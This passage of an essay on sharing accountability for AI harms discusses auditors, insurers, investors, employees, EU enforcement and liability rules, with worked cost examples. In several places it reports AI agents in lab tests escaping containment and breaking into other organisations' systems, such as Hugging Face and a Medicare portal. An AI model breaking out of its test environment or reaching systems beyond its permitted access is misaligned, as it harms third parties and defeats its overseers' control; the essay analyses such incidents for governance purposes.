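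Someone injured by an AI system therefore couldn't be sure of winning a case against the assessor that approved it. Making assessors liable for carelessness, up to a fixed amount that they must insure, would give them something to lose without punishing honest mistakes. Making them liable for every wrong opinion would go too far, since a non-profit with $10 million could not cover a $1 billion loss and might refuse to assess risky models.

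### Audit laws in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits of the largest frontier developers from 2028. This creates steady demand for auditors, but the developers themselves hire them.

California's AB 1405, in the form that the state Assembly passed in 2025, concerns the auditors themselves. From 1 January 2027, it would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before performing any audit that state law requires. The public could report an auditor's misconduct to the agency. This would partly fill a gap in Percy and d'Avila Garcez's figure, which shows nobody to whom an auditor must answer.

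SB 813, in its 2025 form, would let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but a developer could use it as a defence in an injury lawsuit. That would encourage labs to accept assessment, but also to look for a lenient certifier. If a certifier were careless, an injured person could lose her claim against the developer and have to sue the certifier instead. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025.

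### Insurers

Insurers influence companies mainly through price. Suppose a bank's AI system has a 2% chance each year of causing a £10 million loss. Insurance must cost at least £200,000 a year to cover the expected loss. A safety check that halves the chance cuts the expected loss by £100,000 a year, and the insurer can pass some of that saving on to the bank as a discount. This works only if the insurer can estimate the probability reasonably well.

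Many insurers doubt that they can cover AI-related liabilities. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude them from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at the time. From January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI.

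Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He said the main worry was a mistake by one provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once, which the industry could not absorb. Ordinary insurance relies on most clients having a good year when a few have a bad one, but clients that share a model may all have a bad year together.

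Other insurers have started to cover AI specifically. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies from insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Armilla tests the tool first, and the policy might pay if the tool's accuracy later fell from 95% to 85%. An insurer that bases its terms on such a test has a direct stake in the assessment, because it pays if the tool performs worse than the test suggested.

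These exclusions and policies mainly affect deployers and application developers, and there is little evidence that they have changed how frontier labs train or release models. The labs also buy little insurance relative to the claims they may face, and a lab that pays claims itself does not have to meet an insurer's conditions. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source disputed that figure. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle claims.

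### Investors and employees

Investors can change a lab's conduct by attaching conditions to large sums. In 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI but could reduce the amount to $20 billion if the company did not restructure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, though it had other reasons to do so. Investors or lenders could likewise make each payment depend on a completed safety review, but there is little public evidence that any have.

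Market actors can also reverse a lab's decisions, and they do not always use this power to support internal checks. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days. Whether or not the board was right, employees and an investor had overruled the body that was supposed to supervise him.

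Rosenbacke and colleagues want large investment funds to ask each lab who can stop its systems, publish which labs have answered and vote their shares accordingly. These funds may have more reason for caution than a venture capitalist, because they also own shares in many companies that use AI. If a model's failure damaged those companies, the funds would lose money on those shares as well as on their shares in the lab. Fund managers might also have to explain to savers why they ignored a risk that others had identified publicly.

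Employees can influence a lab without owning much of it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested shares of departing staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice within days. The pressure came from former employees and from the press, which depended on people inside the company for the information. The timing also suggests that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 may have influenced the essay Amodei published a few days later calling for a slower pace, though he might already have planned it.

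Speaking to outsiders can be risky for lab employees. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026 for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, but the company disputed this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, an assessor with excellent access to documents may still miss what employees know.

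Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred labs from punishing employees who manage serious safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager. Large labs must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law does not list outside assessors among the recipients, so an employee who reports a danger to METR may have less protection than one who writes to the attorney general. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

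Labs could reduce the remaining risk by agreeing not to punish staff for what they tell an assessor. On 14 October METR proposed that labs allow private interviews with staff, and Apollo's agreement with OpenAI shows that labs and assessors can write terms for such conversations into a contract.

### The European Commission's first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require a company to restrict a model's availability in the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a lab with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion.

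The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

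In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had broken into other companies' systems, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both labs had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In early December the Commission was still assessing the labs' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, at least four months after the labs disclosed the incidents.

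The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is unclear whether the Commission's powers cover these incidents. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but argued that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Some lawyers disagree.

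If those lawyers are right, the Commission can recall a released model but has no power over the internal tests that led to the breaches. The official's interpretation would help only after an escape. Under either interpretation, the Commission could not simply order a lab to stop a dangerous test in time.

The Commission answers to the EU courts, which can overturn its decisions and change its fines, and to the European Parliament, which can question and dismiss it. These checks give it reason to gather good evidence before it acts, which takes time. It also faces pressure from the United States, where Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. An official who worries about a trade dispute might therefore lose more by acting than by waiting.

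### Voluntary promises, public evaluators and government purchases

In the United States, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major labs signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot legally penalize a lab for ignoring it. Trump praised the industry for its "tremendous self-policing".

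The accord may still put some pressure on the labs by giving the press and the public a promise they can quote. OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord. But Altman had already made a more ambitious promise, so the accord may also have given OpenAI an easier standard to meet.

American authorities have stronger tools under older laws. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their powers over charities to secure conditions. One of these lets a safety committee under OpenAI's non-profit parent halt a model's release. Governments thereby changed who inside a lab can stop a release, although the committee has yet to show publicly that it would stop an important product. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers and competition, has also opened an industry-wide investigation of AI labs.

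Governments need technical staff to judge a lab's evidence. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff, and the EU's AI Office had about 125 staff for all its work, much of which is unrelated to testing models. Both have many more people than the six METR employees at Anthropic, but they must cover several labs and many kinds of risk. The UK institute also relies on labs to give it access voluntarily and cannot order them to stop a release.

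Governments also buy AI from companies they have authority over, which gives them both influence and a conflict of interest. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it pressed Anthropic to drop restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

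Rosenbacke and colleagues want governments to demand better safety as buyers, by refusing to buy from suppliers that cannot say who has the power to stop their systems. This could work quickly because it needs no new regulator. But the officials who want a particular system should not judge its safety, for the same reason that a lab should not judge its own. Legislators, courts and public auditors can review the officials' decisions, although secrecy makes this harder in military programmes.

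### Whether outsiders can do more than defer

Jacob Krell, a security executive quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that employee-level access brings as many documents as an employee receives, and a small team may spend most of its time keeping up with them. Governments may also find that a model is obsolete by the time they understand it. If outsiders can only pretend to check a lab, it might be more honest to leave the judgement to the lab.

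An assessor can look for common failures by examining a random sample of a lab's test runs instead of reading them all. If 1% of the runs contain dangerous behaviour, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one such run. The assessor must choose the sample herself and recognise the behaviour when she sees it.

Rare failures are much harder to find this way. Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests found breaches in about one run in 23,500. A sample of 300 runs would have had only about a 1% chance of including one, and a 95% chance would have required about 70,000 runs. To find such failures, assessors need automated searches, and they must test whether the search tools work instead of relying on the lab's assurances. They also need the power to ask about tests the lab did not run.

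Outsiders who lack expertise are limited in what they can conclude, but they do not have to agree with the lab. A regulator that cannot follow a safety argument can ask for a clearer one, hire someone who understands it, or withhold approval. Withholding approval may keep a useful model from patients or businesses, which is easier to justify if the model could help someone attack a power grid than if it occasionally gives bad restaurant advice.

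Governments can also act quickly if they are willing to rely on limited evidence, as the order against Fable 5 showed. Such orders would be less risky if governments decided in advance what evidence to require and which measures they could take.

Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest something similar for the pace of development. Labs would publish how long each new generation of models took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. They would also state in advance which reviews they must complete before the next major step. A lab that kept building while serious questions about the previous generation remained open would accumulate "review debt". The times alone would not show that a model was safe, because a review's length does not determine its quality.

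Such rules would make delay the default when a review is unfinished, so assessors who need more time would no longer have to persuade a lab to wait. Someone would still have to enforce the rules. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but did not use the strongest before the bank collapsed in 2023.

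## Whether sharing accountability weakens it

The main objection to shared accountability is that no one will answer for a risk if every group can leave it to the others. A regulator that shares the supervision of AI labs with auditors, insurers and investors, for example, can always hope that one of them will act first. Percy and d'Avila Garcez reply that each participant would answer for its own contribution, but this works only if people can tell the contributions apart.

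The objection contains three worries. Outsiders may be unable to find out who did what, each party may be able to blame another, and each may take less care because it bears only part of the loss. Political theorists have mostly studied the first two, while economists have studied the third.

### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), a political theorist, called the difficulty of finding the culprit "the problem of many hands". He was writing about governments, where many officials contribute to each policy. As a result, Thompson writes in *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), "it is difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible" for what happens.

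When an organisation causes harm, Thompson would ask whether each official's acts or omissions helped to cause it, and whether the official acted in ignorance or under compulsion. People usually blame either the person at the top or the whole organisation instead. But the person at the top may have had no way to prevent the harm, and blaming the whole organisation treats careless and careful members alike.

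In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) rejects the excuse some officials give that somebody else would have done the same thing. If this excused one official, it would excuse everyone who could have taken her place, and nobody would be responsible. A lab makes a similar excuse when it argues that slowing down would only let a rival build the same model.

Ignorance is a better excuse, but it has limits. It doesn't excuse an executive who failed to foresee a particular mistake but should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff were under pressure to finish quickly. Anyone who gives a testing company like Irregular two or three days to run thousands of simulations should expect some checks to be done poorly.

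Officials who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked all their options. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw his cargo overboard or lose the ship. Regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Similarly, a clinic that has to accept a supplier's contract as offered can still decide which tasks to give the AI tool.

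Thompson rejects the bad excuses but accepts that the individual faults may seem far too small to account for the harm, since a dozen minor errors can cause an enormous oil spill. He therefore proposes appointing specific people to oversee an organisation's structure and correct its defects. If they neglect this task, everyone knows whom to blame for the next disaster. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because people often learn how an organisation works by becoming close to its staff.

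Thompson acknowledges that his solution, ironically, adds more people, though with "more precisely defined responsibilities". His account implies that vague duties weaken accountability more than having many responsible people does.

One of Thompson's examples is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its report deliberately blamed no individual, and one of its chairmen later said that naming people would have destroyed the commission's credibility. Thompson objects that a report that assigns no individual responsibility gives future officials poor guidance. Public accounts of the Hugging Face breach have a similar gap. They show that one OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet in May, but not who should have passed the warning on.

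In that case, many people inside a single company were involved. Making labs answer for everything would therefore not eliminate the problem, because a lab with thousands of employees can lose track of who is responsible, just as a ministry can.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's idea to computers in 1996. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, a group that includes Nissenbaum, apply her analysis to machine learning. She identified four barriers to accountability:

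- Many hands contribute to a system, which hides who caused a harm.
- Developers treat "bugs" as unavoidable, which hides whether anyone was at fault.
- People blame the computer as if it were a moral agent.
- Companies own software but deny liability for it, often through their terms of service.

Only the barrier of many hands depends on the number of parties, so having fewer responsible parties would leave the other barriers in place. Air Canada blamed its chatbot even though the airline alone had dealt with the customer, and a lab can disclaim liability on its own in its terms of service.

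Additional parties can also expose a fault. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, connects Nissenbaum's barriers with the Therac-25, a radiation machine known to have given six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The manufacturer told a hospital in Tyler, Texas, that the machine could not overdose a patient. After a second accident there, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to reproduce the fault. If the hospital had left safety entirely to the manufacturer, more patients might have died.

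### The case for putting the burden on labs

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should minimise the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them. One way to do this is to make the party that can prevent the accident most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", bear the loss. That party will then take any precaution that costs less than the accidents it would prevent.

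Labs often seem to fit the description because they can change a hosted model for all their customers at once. Suppose a lab could fix a fault for $1 million, and 10,000 deployers would otherwise each have to spend $5,000 on filters. The filters would cost $50 million in total, so the lab should fix the fault.

But Calabresi's test has to be applied to one kind of accident at a time. If a hospital's old records system cuts off the end of a model's notes, the hospital is the least-cost avoider. The test also works best when one party's precaution can replace everyone else's. When the lab and the hospital prevent different mistakes, it may be best for society if both take care.

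In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also focus on labs, but for a different reason. They ask whether a law on the most advanced AI should apply to certain models, uses or companies.

Laws that regulate specific models need a way to identify the dangerous ones. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations. The same month, OpenAI introduced o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, which improved their answers by using more computing power when answering questions. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, o1-mini would almost certainly not have been covered, although it outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics.

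Laws about uses avoid this difficulty, but they impose costs on the many businesses that adopt AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power exceeds a set amount. They estimate that five to ten American firms build frontier systems. Regulation of a company can also cover how it protects secret algorithms or guards against sabotage by its own staff, which are not properties of any model.

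The incidents of 2026 support Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running inside OpenAI, and no customer had deployed them. A law that covered only customers' use of AI would have missed both cases. But they limit their proposal to the new risks of the most advanced systems and leave room for other rules. They give good reasons for special duties on labs, but don't show that deployers should have no duties.

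In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue for extending labs' responsibility further. They note that the operator of a nuclear plant can be liable for harm that a third party causes if the operator failed to secure the plant. By analogy, they want AI companies to remain responsible for harm from their systems even when other people misuse them. The analogy works well if thieves steal a model from a poorly protected lab, but less well if a bank uses a sound model to reject loan applicants unfairly, because the bank controls its own lending.

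A lab might also cause more harm than it could pay for. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman therefore proposes that the other frontier labs cover whatever the responsible lab cannot pay after a catastrophe. If the damage came to $200 billion and the lab could pay $50 billion, its rivals would owe the other $150 billion. Riskier firms would pay larger shares, based on measures like computing power and revenue from AI. Friedman expects this to make the labs monitor one another and share safety techniques.

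Whether they would do so depends on how they organise the work. Suppose that monitoring one lab costs $3 million a year and reduces its five rivals' expected payments by $10 million in total. If the rivals share these payments equally, each saves $2 million, so none will pay for the monitoring alone. Together they could hire one monitor for $600,000 each and all be better off. The mutual insurance arrangements of large American law firms, which Friedman mentions, suggest that competitors can cooperate in this way. Even so, a scheme that places the whole burden on labs has its own problem of many hands, and the labs would have to give somebody the job of monitoring.

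### The case for putting it on those who use AI

The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argued for the opposite allocation in a comment to the US government. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) quotes its view that regulators should focus on "operators", the parties that deploy algorithms, because they "make the most important decisions about how their algorithms impact society".

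This is plausible because the same model can summarise a meeting or help decide who gets a mortgage. The deployer chooses the use and often knows the people the system will affect. Rules for deployers can be strict about mortgages without restricting meeting summaries. Banks and hospitals also already have regulators who understand their work.

However, a hospital that carefully chooses how it uses a model cannot remove a dangerous ability that the lab failed to discover. The argument also depends on who counts as an operator. If the word covers only a lab's customers, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no operator, but if it covers anyone who runs an AI system, OpenAI was their operator. The broader meaning is more sensible, but it gives labs substantial duties whenever they run their models internally.

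NTIA concluded that both developers and deployers should be accountable, partly because a company further down the chain may retrain a model in ways that make it safer or more dangerous. NTIA wanted developers to tell deployers what a model is for, and deployers to tell developers what happens in practice.

### Duties that follow roles

Industry groups have developed this middle position further. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published in June 2026 by the software industry group BSA, distinguishes between developers, who make models or complete systems, integrators, who build a model into an application, and deployers, who use the result. BSA wants each company's duties to fit its role.

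The argument is based on what each company knows and controls, because a company could not follow rules about things it does not control. BSA points to privacy laws, which distinguish the company that decides how and why to use personal data from the company that processes it on the first company's behalf.

This is close to the view of Percy and d'Avila Garcez, and it avoids holding a clinic accountable for a lab's training methods. BSA writes that developers generally lack information about how other companies deploy their tools, but a lab can learn a good deal by monitoring its own service, as Anthropic did in the GTG-1002 case. A lab's duties should therefore cover what it could reasonably find out.

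Harm can also occur even when every company has performed its role. Suppose a model produces a slightly ambiguous medical note, the integrator's software shortens it, and a nurse reasonably misreads the result. BSA does not say who should answer to the patient in such a case. It also assigns no duties to assessors, investors or governments. The argument about knowledge and control is sound, but BSA's members have an interest in narrow duties, so these gaps deserve close examination.

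### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of how specialists would allocate responsibility. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. It involved 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

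The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. Experts rated how responsible seven types of actor were for addressing each risk, from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). They rated only risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk varied from 34 to 163.

Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Governance actors, which include governments, regulators and standards bodies, also typically received 4 or 5. People affected by AI without necessarily using it received a median of 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them highly vulnerable.

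The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so an expert could give both a lab and a government a 5, and the medians suggest that many rated both highly. The results therefore support giving labs a special place, but not making them carry the burden alone.

Some experts disagreed with the majority. One argued that users should bear more responsibility than developers, because a manufacturer held responsible for every knife crime would make blunt knives. Another thought labs were the best place to intervene, just as social media platforms are, even though individuals choose what to post there.

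The ratings are hard to interpret because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. An expert could give a lab a 5 because it ought to act, has the skills to act or contributes to the harm. A government might get a 5 because it ought to regulate, even if it did nothing to create the risk. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about the three separately, so their results cannot show whether the ability to prevent harm creates a duty to prevent it.

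The seven types of actor were general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected people. None covers auditors, investors, insurers or employees, so the study provides no ratings for assessors or market actors, two of the six groups that Percy and d'Avila Garcez name.

The findings about users are also unclear. Saeri and colleagues write in their results that users had "at most 'moderate' responsibility", but in their discussion they write that deployers, infrastructure providers and users bore "moderate to high responsibility across many risks". They may have meant the broader range to describe the three groups together, but neither sentence is a safe basis for a firm conclusion about users.

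The sample has limits. About 79% of the experts were from Europe or North America, only nine worked for frontier AI companies, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. As a deployer, the bank would benefit if others carried more of the burden, but according to the paper, the bank did not influence the analysis or conclusions.

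Saeri and colleagues describe the experts' disagreements about who should be responsible as largely normative, meaning that more data would not resolve them. They also recognise that sharing accountability can either provide defence in depth, where one actor's safeguards catch what another's miss, or create an "accountability sink", where responsibility disappears among many actors.

Saeri and colleagues worry that the protection labs and governments provide could weaken at the same time. Competition puts a cautious lab at a disadvantage, which gives it a reason to press governments for weaker rules. They would therefore keep primary responsibility with labs and governments but want other actors to add protection.

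### How sharing a loss affects care

The table uses a hypothetical example to show when sharing accountability produces an accountability sink. In the example, an AI system has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million loss. Taking care would cost the lab $3 million and the deployer $1 million.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
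| Nobody | $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| Lab only | $3 million | 5% | $5 million | $8 million |
| Deployer only | $1 million | 7% | $7 million | $8 million |
| Both | $4 million | 2% | $2 million | $6 million |

It is best for both to take care. The example assumes, though, that each company knows these figures and cares only about its own costs. If the law makes the lab pay for every loss, the lab takes care, because $8 million is less than $10 million, but the deployer has no reason to spend anything. If the deployer must pay for every loss, it takes care and the lab does not. Either way, the total is $8 million.

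Splitting every loss in half also gives a total expected cost of $8 million. If the deployer takes care, the lab's expected cost is $4 million with care ($3 million plus half of $2 million) and $3.5 million without it (half of $7 million), so the lab skips care. The deployer still takes care, because doing so lowers its expected cost from $5 million to $4.5 million.

Sharing accountability dilutes the lab's incentive to take care in this case. The precaution would cost the lab $3 million and save $5 million in expected losses, but half of the saving would go to the deployer. The lab's share, $2.5 million, is less than the precaution costs, so the lab skips it.

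An unequal split can work. If the lab pays a fraction *s* of every loss, it takes care when 5*s* is greater than 3, so *s* must be above 60%. When the lab takes care, the deployer's care saves a further $3 million, so the deployer takes care when 3(1 − *s*) is greater than 1, or when *s* is below about 67%. A lawmaker would have to know the costs precisely to choose a share in that narrow range.

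With three parties, there may be no suitable split of the loss. Suppose an auditor could run a check that cost $1 million and saved another $1.5 million whatever the others did. She would need to bear about 67% of the loss to find it worthwhile. The three parties would then need to bear at least 60%, 33% and 67% of the loss, which adds up to 160%.

A better rule for the lab and the deployer sets a standard of care for each. If only one falls short, it pays the whole loss. If both do, they split it. The lab can spend $3 million on care. Otherwise, it can expect to pay $7 million if the deployer is careful and $5 million if it is not. The deployer can spend $1 million on care or expect to pay $5 million, whatever the lab does. So both take care, and the total cost is $6 million.

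This rule avoids dilution because neither company can pass on part of the cost of its own carelessness. But when both are careful, the victim still has a 2% chance of suffering the loss and would get no compensation for it. The law can fix this by making the deployer compensate the victim when nobody is at fault. The deployer then expects to pay $3 million if it is careful, including $2 million in compensation, which is still less than $5 million. The lab's choice does not change, and the total remains $6 million.

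### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

Contracts can make liability for one party work better than the example suggests. If only the lab is liable, care by the deployer costs the deployer $1 million and saves the lab $3 million. The lab could give the deployer a $1 million discount in return for taking care, and the total would fall to $6 million. The lab would gain $2 million, so the deal is worthwhile only if checking on the deployer costs less than that. A lab might manage such checks with one large bank, but hardly with millions of private users.

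Courts may also set the wrong standard. If a court overlooks the lab's $3 million precaution, the lab can skip it without penalty, and the total returns to $8 million. If the court requires $4.5 million of care that achieves no more than the $3 million precaution, the lab will comply, because taking only the cheaper precaution would cost it an expected $5 million. The total rises to $7.5 million, of which $1.5 million is waste.

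Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 American court case that raised a similar question. A tugboat lacked a working radio receiver, as many tugboats did, and its cargo was lost. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo and found that the tugboat's owner had breached its duty of care. The case is relevant to AI because it means that labs cannot lower the standard by all being equally careless. But the comparison is harder to make for AI, because the price of a radio is easy to find, whereas nobody can say precisely how much risk another month of testing would remove.

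A company that cannot pay full damages has less reason to take care. If the lab in the example had only $40 million, its expected payment for being careless would be 7% of $40 million, or $2.8 million, which is less than the $3 million cost of care. The large labs could pay $100 million, but a catastrophe might cost far more than any of them is worth. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

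An efficient total also does not settle every question of accountability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing only on who must pay leaves out much that matters. For example, a patient may want an explanation and a safer hospital as well as money.

### What keeps shared duties from disappearing

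Sharing accountability need not weaken it if each actor has a named duty, each duty has a standard, and somebody is held responsible when the others fail.

A named duty has to be specific. Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. "Labs bear important responsibility" specifies only who. For Irregular's tests, one specific duty might require Irregular's head of security to confirm to the lab before each test that the agents cannot reach the internet. Another might require a named person at the lab to watch the logs and stop the test if an agent gets out. If these duties had been in place, Meta could not have ended its account with Irregular's misconfiguration, because people would also have asked what the person watching the logs at Meta was doing.

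Each duty needs its own standard because a fixed share of a loss can be too small to make anyone careful. The standard should depend on what the actor could reasonably find out and do, and should not fall merely because someone else has been careless. A lab that skips a cheap test should still be held accountable even if the hospital skipped its own check too.

Even under good standards, some harm will be no one's fault, and some companies will go bankrupt or be impossible to identify. Someone therefore has to answer for the harm when the other parties do not. Cooper and colleagues point out that accountable actors can include people who did not directly cause a harm but can pay for it, can explain it or hold a position of authority.

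The right way to share accountability depends on what the victim needs. An injured patient should be able to turn to the hospital, because she knows it and can find it. Compensation for a catastrophe might have to come from a fund that all the frontier labs support, and from the government once the fund runs out. Compensation doesn't stop an AI system that is still doing damage, so somebody must also be responsible for stopping it. For a hosted model, this should normally be the lab, with a government ready to order it to act.

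This last party must be able to recover money from those who fell below their standards. If the deployer in the example had to pay for every loss and could recover nothing, the lab would have no reason to take care, and the total would be $8 million again.

The same conditions apply inside a single company. OpenAI's new rule for its most serious alerts nearly meets them, because it gives specific people a task and a deadline, and makes stopping the default if they cannot decide.
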